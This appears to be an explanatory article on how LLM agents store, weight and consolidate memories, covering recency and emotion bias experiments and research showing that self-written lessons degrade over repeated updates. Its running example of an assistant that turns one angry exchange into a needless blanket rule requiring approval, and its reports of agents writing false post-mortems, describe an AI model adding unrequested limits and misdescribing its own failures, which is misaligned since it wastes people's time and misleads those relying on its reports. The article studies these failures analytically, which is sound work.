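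MemoryBank gives no direct bonus for emotion or importance. If never recalled, a memory of Ana's shouting would have almost zero retention after ten days, the same as a memory of breakfast from that day. Emotion can still have a lasting influence because a language model summarises the user's "personality traits and emotions" each day. The chatbot merges these summaries into a portrait of the user and includes it in the prompt along with the retrieved memories, so information in the portrait doesn't have to match the current conversation to be included.

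Zhong and colleagues call their rule "exploratory and highly simplified", and later systems have added to it. In *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026), strength increases with the number of recalls, the number of confirmations, importance and emotional salience:

S = a × log(1 + recalls) + b × importance + c × confirmations + d × emotional salience

The letters *a* to *d* are weights, and a minimum keeps *S* from getting too small. Because of the logarithm, each recall adds less than the one before, whereas in MemoryBank every recall counts the same. The system classes a memory as forgotten when its retention falls to 5%, which happens after about three times *S*. A memory that is twice as strong therefore lasts twice as long, whether its strength comes from repeated confirmation or from one emotional scene.

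*Hierarchical Memory for High-Efficiency Long-Term Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) adds user feedback to the scoring. When the agent uses a memory in an answer, the memory gains weight if the user approves of the answer and loses weight if the user disputes it. Without feedback, it fades as usual. This can weaken a false memory that MemoryBank would strengthen by recalling it. But it works only if users object, and a colleague who gets an unnecessary request for approval may just say yes without mentioning that it was unnecessary.

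All these rules favour memories that the agent has used recently or often, and some also favour emotional ones. *Forgetful but Faithful* (Alqithami, 2025) compares six forgetting policies, including random deletion.

### Memory without a formula

Some systems don't calculate a running score. Sheverev and colleagues describe Nemori, which saves an episode only if it is surprising given what the agent already knows. Like prioritised replay, Nemori relies on surprise, but it applies the test before storage. Ordinary exchanges that fail the test aren't saved, so the agent may later have no record of how common they are.

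Memory-R1 learns its rule for what to remember. For each new item, a model decides whether to add it, use it to update an existing entry, delete an entry or do nothing, and it receives a reward when the memory leads to correct answers. After training on about 152 questions, it beat strong earlier systems. The reward encourages the model to favour striking events only as far as they help it answer the training questions, so the choice of questions is important.

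Zep, also known as Graphiti, records when each fact became true and when it stopped being true. If a user moves from Berlin to Lisbon, the agent can treat Lisbon as the user's current city and still answer correctly that they lived in Berlin before the move. Under a decay rule, by contrast, the recency score of a user's address falls at the same rate as that of a passing detail, such as what they had for lunch.

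Anthropic's *Dreams* feature replaces contradicted entries with the latest value, which is a simpler and harsher rule than decay. In the Generative Agents score, recency adds at most one point out of three, so an old memory can still outrank a newer one on importance and relevance, whereas Dreams always keeps the newer of two conflicting entries. Ana's shouting and Ana's help don't contradict each other, so both could stay.

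Other agents manage their own notes. Sheverev and colleagues trace this approach to MemGPT, a 2023 system that treats the context like a computer's working memory. MemGPT has a small block of notes that the model can edit, a queue of recent messages and larger stores outside the context. When the context fills up, the software warns the model, and a running summary replaces the oldest messages. The model uses tools to save notes and search the stores. Coding agents now apply the same principle with plain text files, such as CLAUDE.md files, which hold an agent's notes on a project.

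If an agent reads such a file in full at the start of every session, it doesn't have to select which lines to put in the context. A warning about the colleague's temper would be in the context when the assistant books a meeting or fixes a spreadsheet, as well as when it sends a report to a client. The warning would also keep its full weight until someone edited the file.

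## Do language models overreact to recent or emotional events?

A language model's answer doesn't depend equally on every line it reads, so a warning about the colleague's temper can be in the context without changing what the assistant does. Researchers can measure this dependence by having a model choose repeatedly between options and checking which past results predict its next choice.

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people. Each player was given one of four games and chose 100 times between options A and B without knowing the odds. After every round, players saw what both options had paid. The models played in two formats, with past results either left as earlier messages in a chat or all listed in each new prompt.

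| Option A pays | Option B pays | Better on average | Models choosing B | People choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 (90%) or −10 (10%) | A | 74–90% | 71% |
| 0 | −1 (90%) or +10 (10%) | B | 14–49% | 28% |
| 6 or 0 | 8 or 0, in the same rounds as A | B | 59–96% | 91% |
| 6 or 0 | 9 or 0, in the rounds when A pays 0 | B | 50–61% | 65% |

Overall, the models' choices look fairly similar to people's. In the first two games, both groups mostly chose as if the rare outcome hardly counted, as people often do when they learn the odds from experience.

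The models' round-by-round choices were very different from people's. A rule that picks whichever option paid more in the last round matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices, depending on the model and format, but only 67% of people's. A rule that picks the option with the higher average payoff so far matched 51% to 67% of the models' choices and 65% of people's.

Agreement with the last-round rule in the first game is weak evidence that an agent follows the rule, because an agent that chose B every time would match it about 90% of the time without looking at any results. The fourth game is a better test. Each option wins half the rounds at random, so an agent that always chose the same one would match the rule only half the time. In that game, the rule matched 87% to 100% of the models' choices and 58% of people's.

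In the chat format, GPT-4o mini's choices fitted another rule even better, which is to repeat a choice that has just earned points and otherwise switch. This rule matched 88% of its choices, compared with 78% for the last-round rule. In the second game, where B usually loses a point and A never earns any, a player following this rule goes back and forth between the two, which explains why GPT-4o mini chose B 49% of the time. Both rules depend only on the previous round.

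### How long a big loss matters

After a loss of 10 in the first game, the models mostly avoided B in the next round. One round later, that caution had almost disappeared. People reacted less at first and were least cautious three rounds after the loss, but then grew more cautious again. Horowitz and Plonsky think this happens because people look for patterns in the results, and found no sign of it in the models.

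This counts against the idea that a large loss keeps influencing a model just because it stood out. An assistant that followed the same pattern would ask for approval right after the angry message, then go back to sending reports without asking after one ordinary exchange. A real assistant could behave differently because an angry message may be more striking than losing 10 points in a game, and because a memory system may put the message back into the context each time a client report comes up, keeping it recent.

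Listing the full history in each prompt helped only a little. With the list, Gemini learned to choose B 96% of the time in the third game, but the last-round rule still matched 84% of its choices overall. Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that training models to predict the next word teaches them to rely on whatever came last. The test format may also have contributed, because the models had to answer with a single letter and could not work out an average first.

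### Do newer models still do this?

Both models date from 2024 and are several generations old. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.1, on a related task. Each model made one-off choices between two gambles after seeing either the odds or a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The task tests whether models can use a whole history, but unlike in Horowitz and Plonsky's experiment, they got no feedback between choices.

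Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, came close to the ideal of always choosing the option with the higher average payoff. The correlation with that ideal was between 0.86 and 1 for GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When a list of payoffs replaced the odds, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 barely changed their choices, while the conversational models moved much further from the ideal. GPT-5.1 could hardly have done so well if it had looked only at the last payoff.

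Comparing open models with and without reasoning training suggests that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference. But most of the smaller open reasoning models still chose noticeably worse from lists than from stated odds.

The errors may have changed direction as well. When Ge and colleagues fitted a standard model of risky choice to the results from lists, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to overweight small probabilities slightly, whereas Horowitz and Plonsky's models underweighted them. Seeing all the payoffs at once may make a rare one easier to notice. But Ge and colleagues used only three basic pairs of gambles, and they warn against relying much on the exact fitted values.

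The order of the two gambles also strongly affected conversational models' choices, but it hardly affected those of reasoning models. Horowitz and Plonsky noticed that the GPT agents leaned towards the first option too, so they varied the order. The length of the history was not the problem, since 100 payoffs take up a tiny part of a modern context and many models did better with 100 than with 20. But these lists are short and uniform, so we can't tell from the results how much it matters whether a note about the furious exchange comes at the beginning, middle or end of a very long context.

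### Early commitment and repeated mistakes

Language models can also underreact to recent results. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent chose 50 times per run which of two other agents should do a task, and one of the two was better. Each model did 30 runs. A standard algorithm that gives extra credit to options it has rarely tried ended up mostly choosing the better agent. The language models settled on one agent within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs it was the worse one.

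The two findings are compatible if the models had different information. Horowitz and Plonsky's players saw the outcomes of both options. An agent that gives every task to the same helper presumably learns nothing about the other helper, as in the hot stove effect.

The learning model in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) shows how the same kind of learner could do either. It uses the running average described earlier, updating only the option just chosen, and turns the estimates for options X and Y into a probability of choosing Y:

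P(Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ(V(Y) − V(X))))

Here *V* is the estimated value of an option, and τ sets how strongly a difference between the estimates affects the choice. With a step size of 1, each estimate is the last result from that option. With a small step size and a large τ, the learner can get stuck on one option. Suppose both estimates start at 0, a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0, and the step size is 0.1. One win with Y raises its estimate to 0.1. The learner then picks Y 62% of the time if τ is 5, but 99% of the time if τ is 50. Later losses move Y's estimate toward 0 without reaching it, so it stays above X's estimate as long as the learner doesn't try X.

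Repetition can have a similar effect. In 2025, Schmied and colleagues reported that language models have a *frequency bias*, a tendency to repeat whichever action appears most often in the context. They found it in noughts and crosses and in games that involve choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. Gumaan (2026) notes in *Feedback That Backfires in Games* that reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning reduced this bias without removing it. A frequency bias would reduce the furious exchange's influence on the assistant, since the context would contain many more ordinary exchanges.

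Gumaan studied a more surprising kind of repetition, in which agents repeat illegal moves in games. When an agent makes an illegal move, the software usually writes the move and an error message into the transcript and asks again. That record should make the agent less likely to repeat the move. Gumaan measured the probability of the failed move before and after the record, using eight small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello.

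On average, the record made each token (a word or piece of a word) of the failed move about four times as likely. Almost all of the increase came from the move appearing in the context. A neutral message, "Move received", had nearly the same effect as one explaining why the move was illegal. Adding an instruction not to repeat failed moves didn't help.

The models varied widely around the average. Four of the eight clearly became more likely to repeat failed moves, while Llama-3.2-1B became less likely to. The effect appeared only for illegal moves, not for legal moves that lost the game.

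The effect of writing down a failed move also depended on how likely the model was to make that move beforehand. Writing moves down largely evened out the differences between likely and unlikely ones. If one failed move was 150 times as likely as another beforehand, it was only about two and a half times as likely afterwards. Moves that a model would never have chosen became more likely, and 22% of them became its top choice once they were recorded. Moves that it had been about to make became less likely, as they should, but it still repeated 38% of them. When the software described the failure without naming the move, the models mostly kept their earlier preferences.

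We can't assume that large models do the same. In the OLMo 2 family, the effect was present before any instruction training, and a later stage that trains the model to prefer better answers removed most of it. Gumaan also cites a test of leading models at Chinese chess. Under one set of rules, illegal moves made up a third of all attempts in failed games, compared with about a fifteenth in successful games. But a model that understands the position poorly will make more illegal moves whether or not the transcript encourages them.

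### Does anger change what a model chooses?

None of these experiments involved emotion. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested its effect with the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game that psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty. Players draw 100 times from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a draw but lose money in the long run because of large penalties. The other two pay $50 a draw but make money overall. Players don't know this at first, but good players gradually move to the $50 decks.

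Before the game, the model wrote a short scene meant to evoke anger, anxiety, sadness or happiness without naming the emotion. The scene stayed in the context as if it were the model's own situation. Ho and colleagues tested four open models of up to about 20 billion parameters with three kinds of agent. *Query* agents saw the plain history of results. *ReAct* agents also wrote brief reasoning before each choice. *Reflexion* agents kept a short memory of strategy notes and updated it as they played. Without an emotional scene, the Reflexion agents learned fastest, at about the same pace as people.

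On average, emotion did not significantly affect how well the agents played. But in the human study that Ho and colleagues followed, happy people improved faster early in the game than sad people.

Anger did have an effect in some cases. Among Reflexion agents that ran on GPT-oss-20b and chose badly in the first 20 rounds, angry ones recovered less than neutral ones over the next 20. The transcripts suggest that this model turned early results into firm rules, and anger may have made it follow those rules more rigidly. No other model showed a significant effect of this kind.

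Among the Query agents, anger made Qwen2.5-7B settle on a single deck about 11 rounds earlier and GPT-oss-20b settle later. Neither change led to reliably better or worse choices. With so many combinations of model and agent, a few differences could be due to chance, but the Qwen result probably isn't (p = 0.0003).

The experiment tests the effect of a mood present from the start. It doesn't test memory for an emotional event, because nothing emotional happens during the game and the scene is unrelated to the cards. The result suggests that reading the colleague's furious message wouldn't make the assistant much worse at an unrelated task, such as fixing a spreadsheet. The experiment doesn't test whether the message would change how the assistant handles the next client report, because the message, unlike the scene, contains useful evidence about the task.

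### What an anxiety score can show

In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025), Ben-Zion and colleagues had GPT-4 read accounts of traumatic events and then complete an anxiety questionnaire. Ho and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a model's answers to psychological questionnaires change with the emotional state a prompt creates.

If a model scores higher on the anxiety questionnaire after a traumatic story than after a neutral one of similar length, the story has changed its answers. This effect could matter for a chatbot that talks to distressed people all day. But the questionnaire was designed for people, who can notice their feelings and report them. A language model could give the same answers because it is continuing the tone of the story or playing the part of someone who has been through it, so the score alone doesn't show whether the model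 feels anything like anxiety.

A higher score also doesn't mean that the model will make different decisions, so researchers have to measure decisions directly. Ho and colleagues' models rated their angry scenes as strongly unpleasant and intense, but anger had no consistent effect on how they played. In earlier work that Ho and colleagues cite, however, anxiety-inducing prompts led to more exploration and more bias in a game with two options.

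A score taken just after the story also doesn't show that the change lasts. In a new conversation without the story, the effect should be gone unless the agent has saved something about it.

*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) describes a way to deliberately make an emotional effect last. The method stores an *emotion vector*, a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with an emotion, and adds it back later. In the Iowa Gambling Task, an agent with the stored emotion chose better than one that had only the written rule. The paper calls this a toy version of what might help an agent that once caused a serious outage be careful in new situations. Ordinary written memory doesn't change a model's internal activity directly, so the result doesn't show that an emotional note would have the same benefit. The paper also warns that attackers could plant false emotional memories, and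 that using the method during training could leave the model with something like trauma.

### Designs that favour emotional memories

Some designers give emotional memories extra weight because people seem to remember them better. An exercise in *Agentic Large Language Models* called NEVER ("Negative Emotional Valence Enhances Recapitulation") multiplies the emotional score of negative memories by 1.5. It is based on a finding from psychology that bad events affect people more than good ones.

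The score for emotional strength runs from 0 to 1 before the multiplication, so an extremely negative memory can gain up to 1.5 points from emotion, compared with at most 1 point each for recency, relevance and importance. In the example of Ana, the memory of her shouting had a total of 1.83 and the memory of her help had 2.37. If the shouting has an emotional strength of 0.9 and the help 0.5, the totals become 3.18 and 2.87, and the shouting ranks first even without any recent retrieval. The original importance rating already takes into account how poignant an event is, so the formula counts much of the same emotion twice.

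Students test the rule in a simulated café. Dolores and Maeve are baristas with matching personalities, and both work for Bernard, a moody and sometimes confrontational manager. Only Dolores has the negativity bias. The exercise is a useful example of how to set up a comparison, but it includes no results. One run with one character of each kind would be weak evidence, since two identical agents can also behave differently by chance.

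In *PsychoAgent*, Amanlou, Abed Azad and colleagues (2026) compared two agents that differ only in how they choose emotional memories, which both store separately from facts. Their own agent finds the 30 emotional memories closest in meaning to the present situation, then keeps the 10 with the highest salience. The comparison agent picks the 10 closest in meaning. They tested both on three hand-written conflicts, about an unpaid bill, a stolen idea at work and a betrayed secret. For each conflict, they marked 10 of the 36 emotional memories in advance as critical.

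The salience rule retrieved an average of 9.3 of the 10 critical memories, compared with 5.0 without it. Picking 10 at random would have found about 2.8. But the researchers also set the salience values by hand. In the conflict over the bill, every critical memory had a salience of at least 0.82 and no other memory was above 0.78, so sorting by salience was almost certain to find the critical ones. The relevance check did little to prevent this, because it removed only 6 of the 36 memories. The experiment shows that the rule works as designed when the salience values are right, but not that a language model would assign the right values to real events.

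Retrieving those memories also didn't clearly improve the agent's behaviour. Five people rated the responses without knowing which agent had written them. Their average rating was 4.76 out of 5 with the salience rule and 4.62 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Since every prompt already described the conflict, even an agent with less fitting memories could respond sensibly. Amanlou and colleagues suggest a harder test in which the cause of the conflict stays hidden for several turns.

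They also followed a simulated family for three days. After the agent playing Sara, the mother, reflected on the conflict over the bill, the average salience of her negative memories fell from about 0.88 to 0.52. For Bob, the father, it hardly changed. This is a single example without a comparison group, but it shows that an agent can be designed so that the salience of its memories can fall as well as rise.

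*Dynamic Affective Memory Management for Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) proposes a way to keep a single event from having too much influence. Its agent records how positive, negative or neutral each message is and how strong the evidence is, then uses Bayesian updating to combine this with its earlier estimate. In principle, one angry message from a colleague after many friendly ones would shift the agent's view of that colleague without replacing it. But if the language model overrates the strength of the evidence in a message, that message could still count for too much.

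### Remembering the feeling but not the event

An agent may remember that someone was upset but be wrong about why. *Can Agents Relive Past Experiences?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a store of 8,030 short experiences, each labelled with one of 11 emotions, and 1,103 questions about particular experiences. When the system searched by emotion alone, it found the right emotion 28.7% of the time but the right experience only 4.4% of the time. A test that checked only the emotion would therefore have counted nearly a quarter of the searches as successes even though they returned the wrong experience.

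Searching by the facts worked much better, finding the right experience 71.6% of the time. Adding emotion to the search raised this to only 72.2%, a difference too small to mean much.

Even after finding the right experience, a system can assign it the wrong emotion. Xie and colleagues tried a version that ignored the stored emotion label and inferred the emotion again from the text. This turned 207 correct labels into wrong ones and corrected only 13. An agent that records an emotion when an event happens should therefore keep that record with the event.

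The assistant may remember that the colleague was angry about a report without reliably connecting the anger to what went wrong. If it attributes the anger to a late report instead of the unfinished draft, it may hurry the next report and repeat the original mistake.

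## What is lost when agents turn experience into lessons?

If the assistant saves "send reports sooner" as its lesson from the colleague's anger, it may repeat its real mistake with every report. A lesson leaves out most of the episode behind it, often including the details that would show the lesson is wrong.

### A post-mortem after each failure

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method for turning an agent's experience into written lessons. An agent attempts a task, and an evaluator, such as a set of tests or another language model, scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, a language model reads the record of it, the score and any earlier reflections, then writes down what went wrong and what to do next time. The agent starts the task again with that text in its context.

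In one example from ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks played through text, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It saw both on desk 1 and picked up the mug, then went to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. Its reflection blamed the order of its search, resolved to look for the lamp before the mug, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, the agent went to desk 1, again picked up the mug first, switched on the lamp and succeeded. The note about the lamp's location had helped, but the diagnosis was wrong, and only the diagnosis would still seem to apply in another room where the lamp was somewhere else.

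The agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks when it retried with reflections, 22 percentage points more than an agent that retried without them. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, reflections added 8 points over keeping only the record of the latest attempt. They made no clear difference on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Reflections lowered performance when the agent had no reliable way to check its work. On 50 hard programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% by itself and 68% with reflections and tests, but only 52% with reflections and no tests, because it kept changing code that already worked.

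Reflexion keeps only the latest one to three reflections, which is a strong form of recency weighting. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent that still uses the limit of three. Since each reflection describes one failure, a single episode can supply anywhere from a third to all of an agent's lessons. The damage is limited, though, because the agent uses the reflections only to retry the same task.

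### Rules that gain and lose votes

*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to tasks the agent has not seen before. The agent first collects attempts at training tasks. A language model then reads either a failure and a success on the same task, or a group of successes on different tasks, and edits a shared list of rules. A new rule starts with 2 points. It gains a point when the model upvotes or rewrites it and loses one when the model downvotes it. The software deletes a rule when its score reaches zero. For a new task, the agent receives the whole list, along with records of successes on similar tasks.

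One comparison can create a rule that the agent reads before every later task. Removing the rule takes at least two downvotes, and the prompt allows downvotes only for rules that contradict or duplicate others. The prompt also includes instructions to make rules "GENERALLY APPLICABLE" and not to mention the attempts behind them.

Suppose the assistant compared the furious exchange with an occasion when the colleague approved a draft before it went out. It might add the rule "get approval before sending anything". Nobody reading that rule could tell that it came from one bad exchange in 201, or that the exchange involved a client. The many exchanges about calendars and spreadsheets might never produce a downvote for the rule, because they don't directly contradict it.

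A rule can also keep votes that earlier versions of it earned. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran ExpeL on ALFWorld for 200 rounds of updates. The top rule began with 28 points and gave specific advice about examining one object with another, such as a mug with a lamp. By the end it had 99 points but contained little more than advice to prioritise actions that advance the current goal. A rewrite adds a point even if it replaces the rule's content, so most of those points belonged to earlier rules.

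ExpeL still improved performance. The table shows success rates for agents that ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Memory | HotpotQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 40% |
| Rules only | 36% | 50% |
| Records of similar successes only | 31% | 55% |
| Both | 39% | 59% |

Rules from HotpotQA, adapted with a few examples, also raised accuracy on a separate fact-checking test from 63% to 70%. But the HotpotQA score fell from 39% to 29% when Reflexion-style post-mortems were added to the material the model used to write its rules, which removed nearly all the benefit. Zhao, Huang and colleagues suspect that some post-mortems contained invented explanations. Comparing a failure with a success apparently gave the model better evidence than its own account of the failure.

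### Nineteen puzzles that the model could already solve

ExpeL's agent finished collecting experience before its test began. Zhang and colleagues asked what happens when an agent keeps updating its lessons as it works. Their main experiment used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test. The solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and writes a program that applies the rule to new grids.

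GPT-5.4 solved 19 of these puzzles without memory. It then wrote lessons from correct solutions to the same 19, so failed attempts and wrong answers could not have caused any errors. When the model consolidated all the solutions in one pass, it still solved at least 18 of the puzzles. When it updated its memory after each puzzle and went through the set ten times, it solved only 10 by the end, or 53%.

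The contrast was smaller across ten repeats of the experiment. The model averaged 70.0% when it consolidated the solutions together and 55.8% when it updated after each puzzle. Part of the original fall from 100% probably reflects how the puzzles were chosen, since a model may solve a puzzle once by luck and fail it later. This selection can't explain the 14-point gap between the two methods, which is also large compared with the variation between runs.

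They also tried a larger set of 33 puzzles, each of which GPT-5.4 had solved in at least half of ten runs without memory.

| Memory | Average success | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 |
| After 1 round of updates | 55.1% | 22 |
| After 10 rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

After one round, the average solve rate had barely changed, but the model never solved 11 of the puzzles. It must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The average alone would not show that the lessons had made the model more reliable on some puzzles and unable to solve others.

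The same rise and fall appeared in other settings. On WebShop, the researchers used Agent Workflow Memory, which turns past attempts into reusable procedures. The success rate was 64% with lessons from 8 examples but 20% with lessons from 128, the same as with no memory. Records of the attempts themselves were still useful with 128 examples.

A stronger model with more control over its memory might avoid the problem. To test this, Zhang and colleagues let four models inspect, revise and delete entries in their own memories. Each model worked through 400 updates and was tested on 50 puzzles along the way.

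| Model | No memory | Best result | Updates before best result | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 32 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 64 | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 64 | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 128 | 18% |

All four models scored lower at the end than at their best, though Claude Sonnet 5 still finished above its starting point. GPT-5.5's early gain means little, because one puzzle is worth 2 percentage points and the best of several test scores tends to be a lucky one. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the declines of GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which each lost 11 puzzles.

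### How correct examples become bad rules

Zhang and colleagues identify three ways in which consolidation goes wrong. The first is grouping examples that need different rules. Their puzzles came in six families, which differed in how the solver had to pick out objects in the grid. A model often merged lessons across families when the software forced it to consolidate eight examples at a time. A model that could keep examples unmerged had a clean set covering all six families, but only after seeing 568 examples.

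In a run of ten passes through 19 puzzles, GPT-5.4's memory shrank to a single strategy: treat the largest object as a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out the objects inside. The model then tried a new puzzle that only required erasing every object of one colour. It applied the frame strategy and failed all ten test grids. Without memory, it passed all ten with a program of a few lines.

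Lessons also lose the conditions under which they apply. In an ALFWorld run, the small model GPT-5-nano repeatedly rewrote a memory that GPT-5.4 had started. After 200 updates, 21 of the 38 entries opened with advice to always light the target with a desk lamp, though only 8 of the 48 test tasks involved the lamp. The rewrites had also dropped more useful advice, including that an agent can cool or clean an object without first putting it into the fridge or sink. An agent running Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 test tasks with the original memory, 22 with the final one and 19 with none. A better model might have preserved more, but the GPT-5.4 experiments show that the problem isn't limited to small models.

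The third problem is overfitting to a narrow stream of examples. When a model repeatedly updated its memory on one kind of puzzle, it still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. In a household task, for example, a lesson about putting a heated mug into a cabinet doesn't help when the mug belongs on a countertop.

One bad lesson can do measurable harm. On WebShop, a memory of eight procedures included one for turning to the next page of search results until a suitable item appeared, without defining "suitable" or setting a stopping point. Zhang and colleagues deleted only that procedure. GPT-5.4-mini's perfect purchases rose from 7 to 14 out of 50, and its page turns fell from 421 to 181. GPT-5-mini's perfect purchases rose from 18 to 23. They ran each version only once, but removing a single procedure directly tests its influence. The procedure came from expert demonstrations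 that had all earned full marks, so harmful lessons can come from successful examples too.

### How much of the damage is recency or salience bias?

On ALFWorld, agents that updated their lessons in small batches scored 17 to 38 percentage points lower than agents that consolidated the same episodes in one pass. Scores fell faster when a batch mixed different kinds of task. In neural networks, by contrast, mixing old and new tasks usually reduces catastrophic forgetting.

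One puzzle lesson changed in a way that looks like recency bias. It covered objects inside a frame and originally included mirroring them. A later version replaced mirroring with recolouring, and the final version replaced recolouring with a shift in position. The core of the lesson survived, but its optional step seems to have come from whichever examples the model had merged most recently.

Older lessons also influence newer ones, because the model reads the old lessons while writing new ones. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the causes by restricting what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its memory after each of 400 puzzles. The baseline, GPT-5.4 with no memory, solved 38.6% of the test puzzles.

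| What happens at each update | Accuracy after 400 updates |
|---|---|
| The model can rewrite old lessons | 43.2% |
| It can only add lessons, and sees the old ones | 50.0% |
| It can add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| It can only add lessons, and doesn't see the old ones | 70.0% |
| The software keeps the original solutions and no lessons | 76.6% |

The researchers call rewriting the most damaging step. But banning it gained only about 7 points, no more than the typical variation between runs, while hiding the old lessons gained another 20. That could mean early lessons bias later ones, much as early training data can have a lasting effect on a neural network. But hiding old lessons also prevents the model from skipping new ones as duplicates, so it keeps more information. In one comparison, its memory had nearly five times as many entries. When the model updated its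 memory after every eight puzzles instead of every one, hiding the old lessons no longer helped.

Some of the damage is information loss. Even the model that never saw or rewrote its old lessons did about 7 points worse with lessons than with the original solutions. The loss was larger on ALFWorld, where GPT-5-nano merged 50 entries into one in a single update. The new entry had 4% as much text, and the Qwen3.5-27B agent's successes fell from 37 to 24 out of 48.

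DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse with lessons than with no memory, as did GPT-5.4 on the set of 33 puzzles. Losing information shouldn't cause this, since the agents could still work out each puzzle from the examples in front of them, so the lessons must also have misled them. In a related test, a prompt that described the lessons as tentative hints raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%. Long contexts didn't cause the decline, because padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than 4 points.

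These experiments provide little evidence about salience. In the main one, every episode was a correct solution, and none was more dramatic than the others. The desk-lamp advice is a case of memory bias, because more than half of the entries came from a sixth of the evidence, but lamp tasks were not especially surprising or important. Repeated copying is a more likely cause, since GPT-5-nano often restated its own entries and sometimes duplicated them word for word.

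Most of the damage therefore seems to come from lost detail and overly broad rules, and some from the order of events. An agent's memory can become badly skewed even if the agent doesn't favor striking events. If it does, it could skew its memory further by drawing an overly broad rule from one of them.

### Reflections about the wrong task

Failures give a model more room for error than correct solutions do, because it has to work out what went wrong. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, examined old Reflexion logs from agents that ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They looked for tasks where the agent kept writing the same reflection, using a measure they call the Reflection Repetition Rate:

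repetition rate = reflections that nearly copy an earlier one / (all reflections − 1)

Of 50 ALFWorld tasks that needed at least one reflection, 16 had near copies for at least half of the reflections after the first. A reflection counts as a near copy if its text is at least 85% similar to an earlier one. None of the 121 reflections from those 16 tasks named the object that the agent was supposed to handle. In one case the task was to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The agent saw the correct instructions again at the start of every attempt.

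Deleting old reflections doesn't solve this problem, because the agent can copy its mistake into each new one. The latest three reflections may then all contain the same false account and look like evidence from three attempts, when two only repeat the first.

Dixit and colleagues tested whether these reflections caused the failures by rerunning all 16 tasks without memory. The agent solved two on its first attempt that had originally taken seven and eight attempts. It failed to solve the other 14 within ten attempts. The false reflections may have made those tasks harder, but the experiment shows clear harm in only two cases.

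They then wrote a program to extract signs of failure from the record, such as an action that got "Nothing happens" or one that the agent kept repeating. The model received this list and the task description before writing its reflection. The share of reflections that named the right object rose from 0 to 86%, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. But getting the facts of a failure right evidently doesn't guarantee a useful plan. The agent solved only three of the 16 tasks, one more than with no memory. A newer model, GPT-4o mini, named the right object every time with ordinary Reflexion and still solved only two.

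Stronger models can also draw false lessons from their failures. In one run, Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 its failed attempts at puzzles along with its successes, expecting it to remove bad lessons. Instead, it wrote new bad lessons based on a recurring piece of faulty code. Two of the five lessons in its final memory described moving the strokes of letter-like shapes, which none of the puzzles required.

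### Repairing a failure without learning from it

Reflexion measures success by retrying the same task. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both retries and performance on new tasks. Its agents started with no memory and learned only from failures, without seeing official scores or correct answers. The study tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on four kinds of task with three methods of saving experience. Each model trained on tasks it had already failed three times.

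The lessons helped agents fix some of the original failures but rarely improved results on new tasks. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on new shopping tasks fell from 31 to 24 out of 100 after it trained on failed ones. There were exceptions, such as Qwen3.5-27B, whose score rose from 22 to 32 with a different method. Extending the training to 800 household tasks did not produce steady improvement.

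Three annotators compared samples of the lessons with the episodes they came from and found four kinds of error. The ranges in the table cover 11 combinations of model, method and task. One update could contain several errors.

| Error | Example | Share of updates |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a mistake as a success | Recommending the exhaustive search that used up all the agent's time | 20–44% |
| Blaming the wrong cause | Treating the filters on the wrong shopping page as proof that it was the right one | 25–53% |
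| Losing conditions or adding certainty | Turning "go back before a new search" into "always go back" | 20–35% |
| Giving harmful instructions | Handing over to a human after three failed explanations, even if other repairs remain | 23–43% |

GPT-5.6 Sol generally made fewer errors than Qwen3.5-27B, but it still blamed the wrong cause in 25% to 39% of its updates.

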